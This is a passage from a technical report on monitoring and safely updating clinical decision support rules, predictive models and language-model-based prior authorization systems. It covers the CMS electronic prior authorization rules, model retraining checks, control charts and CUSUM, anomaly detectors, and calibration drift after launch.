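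A correction can also have no effect. Another Partners alert reminded doctors to order blood clot prevention within four hours of admission. It began appearing when it shouldn't after the network customised its codes for the reasons to withhold that treatment. Staff corrected the rule, but the number of alerts stayed the same and fell only after a software upgrade fixed how the record system handled such exclusions. A team that writes down the expected change before a release will recognise an unchanged count as a warning.

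Silent mode is better at finding unnecessary alerts than at finding alerts that should have fired but didn't. The random sample at Partners included only patients for whom the alert had fired, so it left out anyone the alert had missed. One alert warned nurses when they were about to give a dose too soon after the last one, but it never appeared for student nurses. Staff learned of this only when a user reported it. Rare alerts are also hard to check. If a working alert fires once a week on average, the probability that it doesn't fire in two weeks is e⁻², or about 14%.

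A silent run also delays the correction. If the payer hears of a policy change early enough, it can finish the run before the change takes effect. Otherwise, the risk depends on whether the policy has become looser or stricter. If it is looser, the old rule sends newly eligible requests to a reviewer, who can apply the new criterion by hand. If it is stricter, the old rule approves requests that no longer qualify without anyone reviewing them, so the payer needs a temporary rule that sends such requests to a reviewer until the new version is ready.

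If a release goes wrong, the team needs a complete copy of the previous version, including its value sets. The Oregon hospital's record system kept no such copies. But after a policy change, the previous version is outdated, so it is safer to stop automatic decisions on the affected requests and send them to staff.

Restoring an old version also doesn't fix decisions already made under the faulty one, just as Oracle's correction at the VA left wrong entries in the drug data. If the system records the ruleset version number with each decision, staff can find and review the affected cases.

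### Payer requirements in machine-readable form

Hospitals often keep their own copies of payers' requirements, and these copies can go out of date. CMS-0057-F, a rule from the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), should let hospitals query the payer directly instead.

CMS (2024) requires payers to set up a Prior Authorization API, which lets a provider's software exchange data with the payer's. The API must list the items and services the payer covers and identify the documents the payer needs for approval. It must also carry the provider's request and the payer's answer, which can be an approval with its end date or end condition, a denial with a specific reason, or a request for more information. The rule doesn't cover drugs. It applies to Medicare Advantage plans (private plans that provide Medicare benefits), Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program and insurers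 on the federal insurance exchanges.

Payers have had to give specific reasons for denials since January 2026. The deadline for the interfaces varies somewhat by type of payer, but a CMS page updated on 31 August 2026 still listed it as "primarily January 1, 2027".

CMS recommends three technical guides that divide the exchange into steps. Under Coverage Requirements Discovery, the doctor's software checks whether an order needs authorization. Under Documentation Templates and Rules, it receives the payer's questions and fills in the answers it can find in the patient's record. Prior Authorization Support covers sending the request and receiving the answer.

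With these interfaces, a payer that changes its physiotherapy requirement from six weeks to four can edit its questions once, and connected hospitals get the new version the next time they request them. Hospitals have fewer copies to maintain, but a faulty edit by the payer also reaches all of them.

The contents that CMS lists do not include the payer's decision logic. A payer could therefore update its questions but forget to update the rule behind them. The hospital would send exactly what the payer asked for, and the request would still go to a reviewer. Hospitals can partly protect themselves by storing the payer's answers and comparing them over time to see when a requirement has changed.

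Many payers will probably miss the deadline. TechTarget's *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* reports a survey by the Workgroup for Electronic Data Interchange (WEDI), an industry body, in which one in ten payers was completely ready. Nearly two-thirds were at least halfway ready, and 17% had not started. Fewer than a tenth of providers had fully implemented the interfaces, though the rule doesn't require them to.

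In WEDI's April 2025 survey, nearly 45% of payers had not started. According to TechTarget's *WEDI launches testing directory ahead of CMS interoperability rule deadline*, payers named digitizing their prior authorization policies as one difficulty. To digitize policies written for human readers, payers have to settle the same questions of meaning as the analyst who rewrites a rule, so hospitals will need their own copies of these policies for some time after January 2027.

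Large insurers have also made a voluntary promise that goes beyond the rule. TechTarget's *Payers promise standardized electronic prior auths* says that UnitedHealthcare, Cigna, Humana, Aetna and others have promised to adopt a standard electronic process for most medical services, including those under commercial plans, in stages from 1 January 2027. Cigna reported that the commitment could apply to services that make up more than 70% of prior authorization volume by the end of the year.

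In April 2026, CMS (2026) proposed a further rule that would extend electronic prior authorization to drugs. National Law Review's *CMS Proposes Major Changes to Drug Prior Authorization Processes* (2026) gives the proposed compliance date as 1 October 2027. Payers would use the same interface for drugs covered as part of medical care. For drugs covered under the pharmacy benefit, they would use a separate standard that Medicare's drug plans already follow.

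The proposal would also make the three technical guides compulsory, and WEDI (2026) notes that the version CMS now recommends would expire on 1 January 2028. Payers and hospitals would then have to update the interface as its versions expire, along with the rules it carries.

### Changing a predictive model

Developers usually update a predictive model by retraining it on newer cases, which can change its answers for patients unrelated to the reason for the update. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes one form of this called catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned from earlier cases as it learns from new ones. Performance on rare conditions and small groups of patients is particularly at risk. Developers can reduce the loss by mixing old cases into the new training data or by keeping parts of the model fixed.

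Medical device manufacturers generally lock a model once regulators authorize it, and later changes need a controlled assessment. In August 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, the protocol for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can release changes within its limits without another submission.

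The guidance is not legally binding, and manufacturers still have to determine which metrics and thresholds to use when deciding whether to release a change. The European Union's AI Act also allows changes that a manufacturer has documented in advance, but the EU has no equivalent to the FDA's plans.

*AEGIS*, a preprint by Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), proposes a procedure for making these release decisions. In each round, developers retrain the model on a growing pool of cases and test it on a fixed "golden" set that they never train on. They also check the newest batch of patients for drift. The procedure then gives one of four decisions about the new model and, separately, can raise an alarm about the model already in use. The preprint frames each output as the answer to a question. The thresholds below come from its test with a model that detects sepsis, a life-threatening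 reaction to infection.

| Output | Question | Main trigger in the sepsis test |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Is the new model safe? | Sensitivity below 0.65 |
| Clinical review | Does it need human validation? | Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below the first model's |
| Conditional approval | Does it need closer monitoring? | Drift score between 0.30 and 0.70 |
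| Approve | Does it pass all checks? | No trigger above |
| Alarm | Is the model in use still safe? | Poor results on new patients, or drift score above 0.90 |

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model detects, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis that it correctly clears. The four decisions have an order of priority, so a model that fails the safety check is rejected whatever else it does well. The alarm is separate because rejecting a new model doesn't make the old one safe. If the new model is rejected and the alarm is raised about the old one, the hospital has no reliable model and needs to rely on its staff.

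The sepsis test ran for 11 rounds on intensive care records. The first six used ordinary data from one hospital, and the procedure approved every model. The team then deliberately introduced problems to see whether each produced the intended decision. Patients from a second hospital raised the drift score to 0.412 and led to conditional approval. When the team mixed such patients into the training data, sensitivity fell to 0.702, against 0.723 for the first model, and the new model went to clinical review. In the last round, 25,000 corrupted records lowered sensitivity to 0.428, and the procedure rejected the model and raised the alarm.

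In that last round, the area under the ROC curve was still 0.912, compared with 0.922 at the start. This common metric measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, regardless of the cut-off above which the model reports sepsis. A release check that used only this metric could have passed a model that missed 57% of sepsis cases.

Another round shows a weakness in the procedure. One round after sending the model with a sensitivity of 0.702 to clinical review, it approved one with a sensitivity of 0.697. The team had distorted the data of 100 new patients, which set off the alarm about the model in use. When Afdideh and colleagues tested a version of their logic without the alarm, it would have sent this model to clinical review as well. They argue that a risk to the model in use strengthens the case for replacing it. That may be so, but the replacement missed slightly more sepsis than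 the model sent to review one round earlier, so a clinician should probably review it first.

The team built these problems to produce particular decisions, so the rounds test the logic rather than its ability to catch real faults. A separate test used real differences between the two hospitals. With batches of 100 patients, the drift score was always higher for the second hospital than for the first, but it never reached the 0.30 threshold. It reached that threshold in 11% of batches of 200 and in every batch of 500, with no false alarms. No batch reached the 0.90 needed for the alarm, so drift alone would not have set it off, even after a change as large as moving to another hospital.

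A second study used a model that outlines brain tumours on scans, and a simpler procedure that could only approve or reject each new version. Models were scored from 0 to 1 on how closely their outlines overlapped with the correct ones. A new model had to score at least 0.676 and match the last approved model, so the required score rose with each approval. After a model scored 0.742 in the seventh round, the procedure rejected the next five. The first of these scored 0.723, higher than two models approved earlier. Results for individual scans varied widely, so the difference of 0.019 may partly reflect chance, but the rule allowed no margin for this. On the newest scans, the rejected models scored as high as 0.931. Someone would have to judge whether the old test scans still resembled those of the hospital's current patients.

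The same difficulty is worse when a guideline changes. Experts labeled the golden set under the standard that applied at the time, so a model that has correctly learned the new standard loses points on the old labels, and the procedure may reject it. The drift score won't show the cause because it compares only the inputs. Before retraining for a new guideline, developers therefore need to relabel the affected test cases and measure the old model again on the new labels.

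### Changing a language model's documents, instructions or version

A system built on a language model can change in three places: the policy documents it retrieves, the prompt (its standing instructions) and the model itself.

When a payer uploads a new edition of a policy, it must keep the old edition for appeals and for requests that fall under the earlier dates. To keep the model from retrieving the wrong edition, the payer can label each with its start and end dates. The software can then use the date that governs the case to select the edition before the model searches the text. If the system has converted the policy into rules, someone also has to convert the new edition and check the result.

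Prompts can contain outdated policy too. A prompt may include a worked example that refers a patient with five weeks of physiotherapy to a reviewer, and the model may follow that example even when it is also given the new policy. Editing the prompt can also affect unrelated answers, so a small change in wording needs the same full replay as a new rule.

Replacing the model can affect every decision. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 answered the questions of a radiology training exam twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. They also cite a broader evaluation that found GPT-4 became worse at following users' instructions over time. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these results can't be assumed to hold for current ones, but they show why a prompt that works with one version needs testing again with the next.

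Some differences between two runs are due to chance. If a model approves a borderline request nine times out of ten, two runs will differ on it 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even if nothing has changed. In a replay, the team should run the old setup at least twice and use the difference between those runs as a baseline. If two runs of the old setup differ on 3% of requests, and the old and new setups differ on 11%, most of the difference comes from the change. Reviewers can start with the requests where the old runs all gave the same result and the new run gave a different one.

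Changing one part at a time makes it easier to trace such differences to their cause. For each decision, the software should store the passages it retrieved and the versions of the policy, prompt and model it used.

A payer can keep its old documents and prompts indefinitely, but a vendor that hosts the model may withdraw an old version. If the vendor offers fixed versions, the payer can stay on one while it tests the next. Once the vendor retires the old version, the payer cannot return to it, so it needs another tested model or enough staff to handle the requests by hand.

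## Automatic detection of unusual patterns

After a system is released, another department may renumber a drug or an outside service may stop responding. Tests before release can't cover such changes, so automatic anomaly detection looks for their effects in counts of the system's inputs and outputs. It doesn't need the correct answer to any case, so it can run every day, long before a diagnosis or an appeal shows whether a decision was right.

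### What to count and what to compare it with

| Count | A fault that can change it |
|---|---|
| Share of requests with a blank field | A new order form stops sending the weeks of physiotherapy |
| How often each code appears | A laboratory gives a test a new code |
| Alerts per day, or per eligible patient | A rule loses its connection to an outside service |
| Share of alerts that users override | A rule fires for the wrong patients |
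| Share of requests approved or sent to a reviewer | An analyst enters the wrong threshold |

Counts of inputs can give the earliest warning. At the Brigham, a daily count of drug codes would have shown the new code for amiodarone as soon as doctors began using it, about a year before the number of alerts began to fall. Someone would still have had to look up which rules used the old code.

Guan and colleagues describe two common tests for comparing a data field between periods. The chi-square test compares how often each category, such as a diagnosis code, appears. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares numerical values, such as ages, using the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If 30% of last year's patients and 42% of this month's were under 50, and the gap is no wider at any other age, the test statistic is 0.12. Chance could easily produce a gap that large with 100 patients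 this month, but almost certainly not with 1,000.

The baseline can be a fixed period or a moving one, such as the last eight weeks. A moving baseline adjusts as a hospital grows, but it also adjusts to a slow fault and can hide it. The amiodarone alerts declined so gradually that each month looked much like the one before. A fixed baseline would show such a decline, though it goes out of date as the hospital changes. For a fault present from the first day, like the one in the QRISK2 calculator, staff can instead compare the count with another site's, or with the number expected given how many patients qualify.

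### Control charts

A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, plots a count over time with a line for its mean and a limit on either side. If alerts occur independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The usual limits are three standard deviations from the mean, c:

c ± 3√c

For an alert that fires 200 times a month on average, the limits are 200 ± 3√200, or about 158 to 242. If nothing changes, the monthly count falls outside them by chance about 0.3% of the time, or once in about 30 years.

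If a fault doubles the monthly number of alerts from 200 to 400, the first month's count is far above the upper limit. A fault that removes 5% of the usual 200 alerts is much harder to detect, because the mean only drops to 190. Each month then has a less than 1% chance of falling below the lower limit of 158, so the alarm takes about ten years on average.

A rare alert can stop firing without crossing the lower limit on a control chart. That limit is the mean count minus three times its square root, so it is below zero when the mean is below nine, and a count of zero can't cross it. An alert that fires 200 times a month averages fewer than seven a day, so a daily chart can't show that it has stopped. Tracking the time since the last alert works better. At 200 alerts a month, the probability of no alert on two given consecutive days is about one in 600,000.

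The chart also assumes a steady mean, which few alerts have. Suppose an alert fires 40 times on a weekday and ten times on a weekend day. Its daily mean is about 31, with limits of about 15 and 48. Every weekend would then trigger an alarm, while the weekday count could fall by half without triggering one. Separate baselines for weekdays and weekends solve both problems.

For a rate, such as the share of requests that software refers to a reviewer, the limits depend on the usual rate p and the number of requests n:

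p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose a payer's software refers 20% of 4,000 monthly requests, and a fault makes it refer all 50 requests from one clinic. The overall rate rises only to 21%, which is within the control chart's limits of about 18% and 22%. A separate chart for the clinic would have limits of about 3% and 37%, so a rate of 100% would be obvious. But the clinic's chart would probably miss a rise from 20% to 30%, because 50 requests are too few.

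### Adding up small losses

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls instead of judging each month separately. To look for a drop from 200 alerts a month to 190, an analyst can use the midpoint, 195, as the reference value. If xₜ is the number of alerts in month t, the sum is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 195 − xₜ), with S₀ = 0

A month with fewer than 195 alerts raises the sum, and a month with more lowers it. Because the sum can't go below zero, a run of high months can't hide a later loss. The chart raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold, h. In these six invented months, every count is well within the control chart's limits, but the sum has begun to rise:

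| Month | Alerts | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 203 | 0 + 195 − 203 = −8 | 0 |
| 2 | 188 | 0 + 195 − 188 | 7 |
| 3 | 192 | 7 + 195 − 192 | 10 |
| 4 | 199 | 10 + 195 − 199 | 6 |
| 5 | 185 | 6 + 195 − 185 | 16 |
| 6 | 187 | 16 + 195 − 187 | 24 |

Suppose h is 80. While the alert works, counts average 200, which pulls the sum down by five a month, so the sum usually stays near zero. A standard approximation gives one false alarm in about 40 years. After a 5% loss, the sum rises by five a month on average and takes about 16 months to reach 80. That is much sooner than the control chart's ten years, but by then about 160 alerts have been lost.

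Lowering the threshold to 40 would cut the wait to about eight months, but it would also produce a false alarm for each alert about every four years. A hospital with 200 such alerts would get about 46 false alarms a year, compared with five at the higher threshold.

Larger counts help more. If several hospitals share a rule that fires 2,000 times a month, a CUSUM with a similar false-alarm rate can detect a 5% loss in two or three months. Pooling works only if the fault affects all of them, since a loss at one small hospital would be too small to detect in the total.

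### How well two detectors worked

Kassakian and colleagues tested control charts on the Oregon hospital's logs, which covered 226 rules and 8,300 alert-months (one alert-month is one alert active for one month). One of the researchers first looked at a graph of each rule's alerts and picked out 21 that seemed abnormal. The team investigated and found that four were malfunctions and eight were expected changes, but could not explain the other nine.

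The team then checked whether control charts would have picked out the same rules. Any of four patterns counted as an alarm:

- one point more than three standard deviations from the mean
- two of three consecutive points more than two standard deviations away, on the same side
- eight or more points in a row on the same side of the mean
- six or more points steadily rising or falling

The charts were usable for only 154 of the 226 rules because the others had no stable period to serve as a baseline. Among those 154, the charts flagged 62 rules, including 18 of the 19 that the reviewer had picked out, for a sensitivity of 95% and a positive predictive value of 29%.

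Both percentages measure agreement with one reviewer's visual judgment. A second reviewer, who didn't know the first one's verdicts, classified a sample of ten graphs the same way, but that sample is small. Kassakian and colleagues report chart signals for three of the four malfunctions, so only about 5% of the 62 flagged rules had a confirmed fault, much lower than 29%. The true share may be higher, because some of the unexplained cases were probably faults and nobody investigated the 44 flagged rules that looked normal to the reviewer.

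Chance probably accounts for many of those 44. If 154 rules run normally for a year, about five monthly points will fall outside the limits of three standard deviations, and runs of eight points on the same side of the center line will add about seven more alarms. The logs covered five years, so chance would produce more alarms than this, although not every rule was active throughout.

Partners HealthCare used a different method for its weekly checks. Its algorithm fits a forecasting model that updates an alert's expected level with each new count:

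new level = α × latest count + (1 − α) × previous level

The software chooses the value of α, between 0 and 1, that gives the best forecasts. If counts vary around a steady mean, a low α works best because it averages over many days. If the level has shifted, a higher α works better because older counts no longer reflect the current level. The algorithm flags any alert with an α above 0.3.

Partners tested it on 380 graphs that two members of the team had classified. The algorithm flagged 75.0% of the graphs they considered abnormal and left 96.2% of the normal ones alone. Abnormal graphs made up 30.0% of those it flagged, and normal graphs made up 99.4% of the rest. These percentages imply that it detected six abnormal graphs, missed two, raised 14 false alarms and left 358 normal graphs alone.

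| | Oregon control charts | Partners algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal according to reviewers | 19 of 154 | 8 of 380 |
| Detected | 18 (95%) | 6 (75%) |
| Normal but flagged | 44 of 135 (33%) | 14 of 372 (4%) |
| Positive predictive value | 29% | 30% |

The predictive values are nearly the same, even though the Partners algorithm flagged a far smaller share of the normal graphs, because it had far fewer abnormal graphs to find, which lowers any detector's predictive value. With only eight abnormal graphs, its sensitivity is very uncertain, and one more miss would have reduced it to 63%.

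In live use at Partners between November 2016 and September 2017, the algorithm flagged 128 apparent changes in alert patterns, and staff reviewed 97 of them. Five led staff to correct a rule, 63 were real changes that needed no action, 24 were false alarms, and five were still under investigation. Staff therefore corrected a rule for about one in 19 of the changes they reviewed, or about 5%, which is similar to Oregon's rate.

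### Other ways to detect a change in alerts

*Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions* (Ray, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) compares six models on four Brigham alerts with known faults. Most of the models look for changepoints, the dates on which a series moves to a new level.

| Model | How it looks for a change | Faulty alerts it detected |
|---|---|---|
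| Poisson changepoint | Finds dates when the mean count changes | Lead testing, pneumococcal vaccine |
| Bayesian changepoint | Estimates the probability of a change at each date | Lead testing, pneumococcal vaccine |
| Hierarchical divisive changepoint | Splits the series where the two parts differ most, then splits the parts | Lead testing, pneumococcal vaccine |
| ARIMA | Forecasts each count from earlier ones and looks for large errors | Lead testing, pneumococcal vaccine |
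| Seasonal hybrid ESD | Removes the seasonal pattern and looks for extreme values | Lead testing, pneumococcal vaccine |
| E-divisive with medians | Compares medians, so single extreme days matter little | Amiodarone |

The lead-testing alert stopped abruptly, while the amiodarone alert declined gradually over years. A hospital that chose one model could therefore miss a fault that another would detect. Four alerts are too few to rank the models. Because all four were faulty, the test also gives little idea of how many working alerts each model would flag.

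The models also need to detect changes quickly. A researcher looking back over several years can see the counts both before and after a change, but a hospital needs an alarm within days. *Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring*, by Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht, describes a method for this setting. It uses the last 140 days to estimate and remove the weekly pattern. Then, for each of the last 14 days, it calculates how much better the counts fit separate means before and after that day than a single mean. The largest improvement is the current day's score. The calculation allows for occasional extreme values, so a single odd day has less effect.

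Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 rules with 22 known changes. At almost any rate of false alarms, it detected changes sooner than the established methods they compared it with. They also simulated changes in four other rules. The method clearly outperformed the others when alerts doubled, halved or changed by a third or a half. When alerts rose by a fifth or fell by a sixth, it was not significantly better than the others, including one that assigned scores at random. The researchers chose not to use a CUSUM because it needs a reference value, which is hard to set when the normal level keeps shifting. But a CUSUM can accumulate evidence over many months that a 14-day window would discard, so a hospital may want both.

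### Images, single records and language models

Software first has to turn an image into numbers, because an image has no codes to count. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, did this for two commercial tools that look for abnormalities on chest X-rays. They ran previously taken X-rays through the tools at two large National Health Service (NHS) trusts in Britain, 898 at one and 564 at the other. Each trust kept its images and shared only summary results. Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform, took part in the study.

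To check the inputs, the researchers used a separate model to convert each image into a long list of numbers, which they reduced to 27 combined measures. They then calculated how far each image was from the average on all 27 together, which flagged 78 of the 898 images. According to Luis and colleagues, 90% of the flagged images had quality issues, most often poor positioning, though their breakdown by cause covers only 66 of the 78 (85%).

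The researchers set the threshold so that about a tenth of these same images would exceed it, which means the method would have flagged a similar number even if every image had been good. They also don't report how common quality issues were among the unflagged images, which would show how much better the method is than picking images at random.

In *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records*, Röchner and Rothlauf (2023) tested two methods on 21,104 tumour records from a German cancer registry. One looked for records with few common combinations of values. The other used a neural network to compress and reconstruct each record, and looked for records that it reconstructed poorly. For each method, experts judged 28% of the 300 records ranked most unusual to be implausible, compared with 8% of 300 random records.

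The methods thus made the experts' search about 3.5 times as efficient, but they detected only 22% and 26% of the implausible records in the random sample. An unusual record can also be correct. For example, breast cancer in a man is rare but plausible, unlike prostate cancer coded for a woman, which is impossible.

Luis and colleagues monitored the X-ray tools' outputs with a version of CUSUM that adjusts for each patient's age and sex. For each finding, such as a mass in the chest, a statistical model estimated the probability p that the tool would report it for that patient. To detect a doubling of the odds of a report, the chart adds ln(2/(1 + p)) when the tool reports the finding and subtracts ln(1 + p) when it doesn't. If p is 0.1, a reported finding adds 0.60 and an unreported one subtracts 0.10. A reported finding therefore adds more when the patient's age and sex made it unlikely.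 The researchers used a second chart to detect a halving of the odds.

Four findings crossed a limit, three from one tool and one from the other. The vendors did not update either tool during the study. Luis and colleagues set each limit to give a false alarm about 5% of the time and did not correct for the number of charts. If each tool reported 20 findings, there would be 80 charts, and chance alone would produce about four alarms.

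The researchers also measured how often four human readers at each trust accepted the tools' results over ten sessions. Agreement was stable at one trust. At the other, it rose from about 70% to 83% in the fitted model. This may be a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or the readers may have learned when the tool was reliable. The study had no correct answers for comparison, so the researchers could not tell which explanation was right. No single reader's CUSUM crossed its limit.

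The input and output results come from only one trust because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted the other trust's. A hospital that wants to investigate an alarm needs to keep such data longer, especially since slow faults can take months to detect.

Monitoring a model's outputs can also reveal a change in patients. Guan and colleagues describe a method that compares a chest X-ray model's predicted probabilities for 14 diseases between periods. The method needed no confirmed diagnoses to detect the shift that COVID-19 caused, and it became more sensitive when combined with features of the images.

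A payer that uses a language model to review requests can count the model's approvals, referrals and answers that other software cannot read. These totals may stay the same even if many individual answers change. In the earlier example, two models each got a different 8% of requests wrong and disagreed on 16%. If their errors balanced out, switching from one to the other would not change the referral rate. The payer can detect such a switch by sending the same 100 invented requests every night and comparing the answers with the previous night's. About 16 of the answers would change.

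This check separates a change in the software from a change in the patients, because the test requests stay the same. Staff still have to allow for answers that vary by chance, and 100 requests can miss a narrow fault. If a fault affects 1% of requests, a random set of 100 has about a 37% chance of missing it. Staff can also track the model's confidence in its answers, but Guan and colleagues warn that confidence scores work less well if they don't match how often the model is right.

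### An alarm reveals a change

A change in a payer's decisions can be hard to interpret, as a Senate investigation of Medicare Advantage plans shows. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, covers the three largest Medicare Advantage companies. According to the report, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care, such as a stay in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital, rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022.

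A control chart would very probably have raised an alarm for a change this large, but it would not have shown whether the denials were wrong. UnitedHealthcare was introducing several kinds of automation in those years. In early 2021, it tested a model that made reviews faster and increased denials, according to the minutes of an internal committee. The minutes attributed the increase to evidence against approval that the original reviews had missed. If that is right, some of the earlier approvals were mistakes and the new rate was more accurate. But the model may instead have led reviewers to reject patients who met the criteria, in which case the old rate was more accurate.

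People can also change a denial rate without a software change. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals, the most expensive kind of post-acute care, grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after the company held training sessions on reviewing requests for this care. The Subcommittee's evidence did not show how much Humana used automation to deny requests.

The number of patients denied care can rise even when the denial rate is stable. CVS's denial rate for post-acute care stayed about the same, but the requests it put through prior authorization rose by 57.5%, while enrolment grew by about 40%. More patients therefore received denials, though a chart of the rate would have shown nothing unusual. A payer that also charts the number of requests would see the increase.

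The overall denial rate can also hide differences between services. In 2022, Humana denied requests for post-acute care more than 16 times as often as requests in general. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended that CMS collect figures for each type of service and audit insurers whose denial rates rise notably.

Appeals provide some of the missing evidence about error. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises two reports by the inspector general of the US health department:

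| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that ended in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing | 12% | 18% | 95% |

The service with the lowest denial rate had by far the highest share of successful appeals, so a high denial rate is a poor guide to where the errors are. The 95% success rate doesn't apply to every denial, since patients appealed fewer than a fifth of them and probably chose the stronger cases. KFF also notes that an insurer may reverse a denial to avoid an independent review, because losing one could lower its quality rating.

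### The cost of false alarms

If only one alarm in 20 leads to a repair, staff may learn to ignore alarms, as doctors do with alerts they keep overriding. Investigating alarms also takes a lot of work. In Oregon, the team searched edit records and work logs and consulted analysts, pharmacists and clinical departments, but couldn't explain nine of 21 anomalies.

The number of alarms matters more than the percentage that are false. Kassakian and colleagues estimate that a hospital with more than 200 alerts will probably find one or two malfunctions a year. If one alarm in 20 reflects a real malfunction, that means 20 to 40 alarms a year, or less than one a week. Partners had about 12 a month, but it was monitoring about 570 alerts and reminders by June 2017. Staff can often dismiss an alarm by looking at the graph, and the lead-test alert at the Brigham shows how much harm a missed malfunction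 can do.

This reply is weaker for a hospital that monitors every code, site and patient group separately. A hospital with 200 rules at each of ten sites would have 2,000 daily counts. Even if all of them behave as the chart assumes, limits of three standard deviations will produce about five false alarms a day. Limits of four standard deviations would cut this to about one a week, but for an alert that fires 200 times a day on average, they would also widen the normal range from 158–242 to about 143–257. A hospital could use the narrower limits for its most important rules and the wider ones for the rest.

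Because faults are rare, staff should expect most alarms to be false, even from a good detector that works as designed. About 2% of the graphs in the Partners test were abnormal. If only 0.5% had been, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a positive predictive value of about 9%.

Information about known events can help staff identify many false alarms. At Partners, an imaging alert triggered an alarm on 4 July because doctors ordered fewer scans on the holiday. Software upgrades and clinic openings or closures also triggered alarms. If staff keep a calendar of such events, the software can attach the likely explanation to each alarm, but it shouldn't suppress the alarm, because upgrades also cause real faults. Guan and colleagues also describe H-LLM, a system that uses a language model to work out why another model's performance has declined. It reduced false detections in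 tests on healthcare and finance data.

Early detection also makes each investigation easier. The Oregon team was looking for the causes of changes up to five years old. Kassakian and colleagues think the unexplained anomalies would have been much easier to resolve in near real time, when the analyst who made a change is more likely to remember it. But an alarm is of little use for finding an outdated rule that leaves every count unchanged.

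## Measuring accuracy when outcomes arrive late

Counts of alerts and denials can show that a system has changed, but to find out whether it is wrong, staff need to compare its outputs with the correct answers. For a sepsis model, the correct answer is whether the patient developed sepsis. For a payer's rule, it is whether the request met the policy in force at the time. Staff often get these answers late, and sometimes not at all.

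### Discrimination and calibration

An if-then rule gives a yes or a no, so staff can count how often it was right. They can judge a predictive model, which usually gives a risk such as 12%, by its discrimination and calibration.

Discrimination is how well the model's scores separate patients who have the outcome from patients who don't. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome received a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

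Calibration is how well the predicted risks match what happens. In this invented example, a model is perfectly calibrated at launch, and then a new treatment halves every patient's risk:

| Predicted risk | Patients | Events predicted | Events at launch | Events with the new treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| All | 1,000 | 72 | 72 | 36 |

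The AUC falls only from 0.78 to 0.77 because the model ranks patients almost as well as before. But it now predicts twice as many events as occur. If the hospital reviews everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%, staff review 400 patients, but only 100 of them still have an actual risk that high.

Analysts often summarise calibration with two numbers, an intercept a and a slope b, which they get by fitting

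log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

Perfect calibration gives a = 0 and b = 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of 0, a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to a real risk of about 18%, and a predicted risk of 90% to a real risk of about 82%.

The AUC can also fall when nothing is wrong with the model. Suppose the model correctly predicts a 5% risk for low-risk patients and a 40% risk for high-risk patients. If the two groups are the same size, the AUC is 0.75. If the hospital's admissions shift to 90% high-risk patients, the AUC drops to 0.57, although every predicted risk is still correct. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), a paper on credit-risk models, notes that the mix of cases affects the AUC in this way and tracks the calibration slope instead.

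### Four systems followed after launch

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems at one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody retrained the models or changed their thresholds. The table compares the systems' results before launch, in the first six months of use, and later.

| System | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
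| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: adverse outcomes, from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

For the deterioration and sepsis models, the AUC fell by only 0.01 in the first six months, which could be chance, while the calibration slope fell by 0.13. A hospital that checked only the AUC would have noticed this problem late. Across the four systems, the average slope was already 0.08 lower in the first three months than before launch (95% interval 0.05 to 0.11), and the average AUC was 0.01 lower (0.00 to 0.02).

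System D fits poorly with Kopanitsa's conclusion that calibration drifts earlier than discrimination. The two measures have different scales, so it is fairer to compare the share of each that was lost, counting the AUC from 0.5, the level of guessing. System D lost about 8% of both in the first six months, and its losses later reached 19% for discrimination and 14% for calibration slope. Hospitals therefore need to track both measures.

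It is also unclear whether System A overestimated or underestimated risk. Its later intercept was −0.36. If Kopanitsa fitted the intercept and slope together, a predicted risk of 5% corresponded to a real risk of about 8%, so the model underestimated risk for most patients. If the intercept was fitted separately with the slope fixed at 1, as is also common, −0.36 means that the model overestimated risk on average. The paper doesn't specify the method, which a hospital would need to know before adjusting its threshold.

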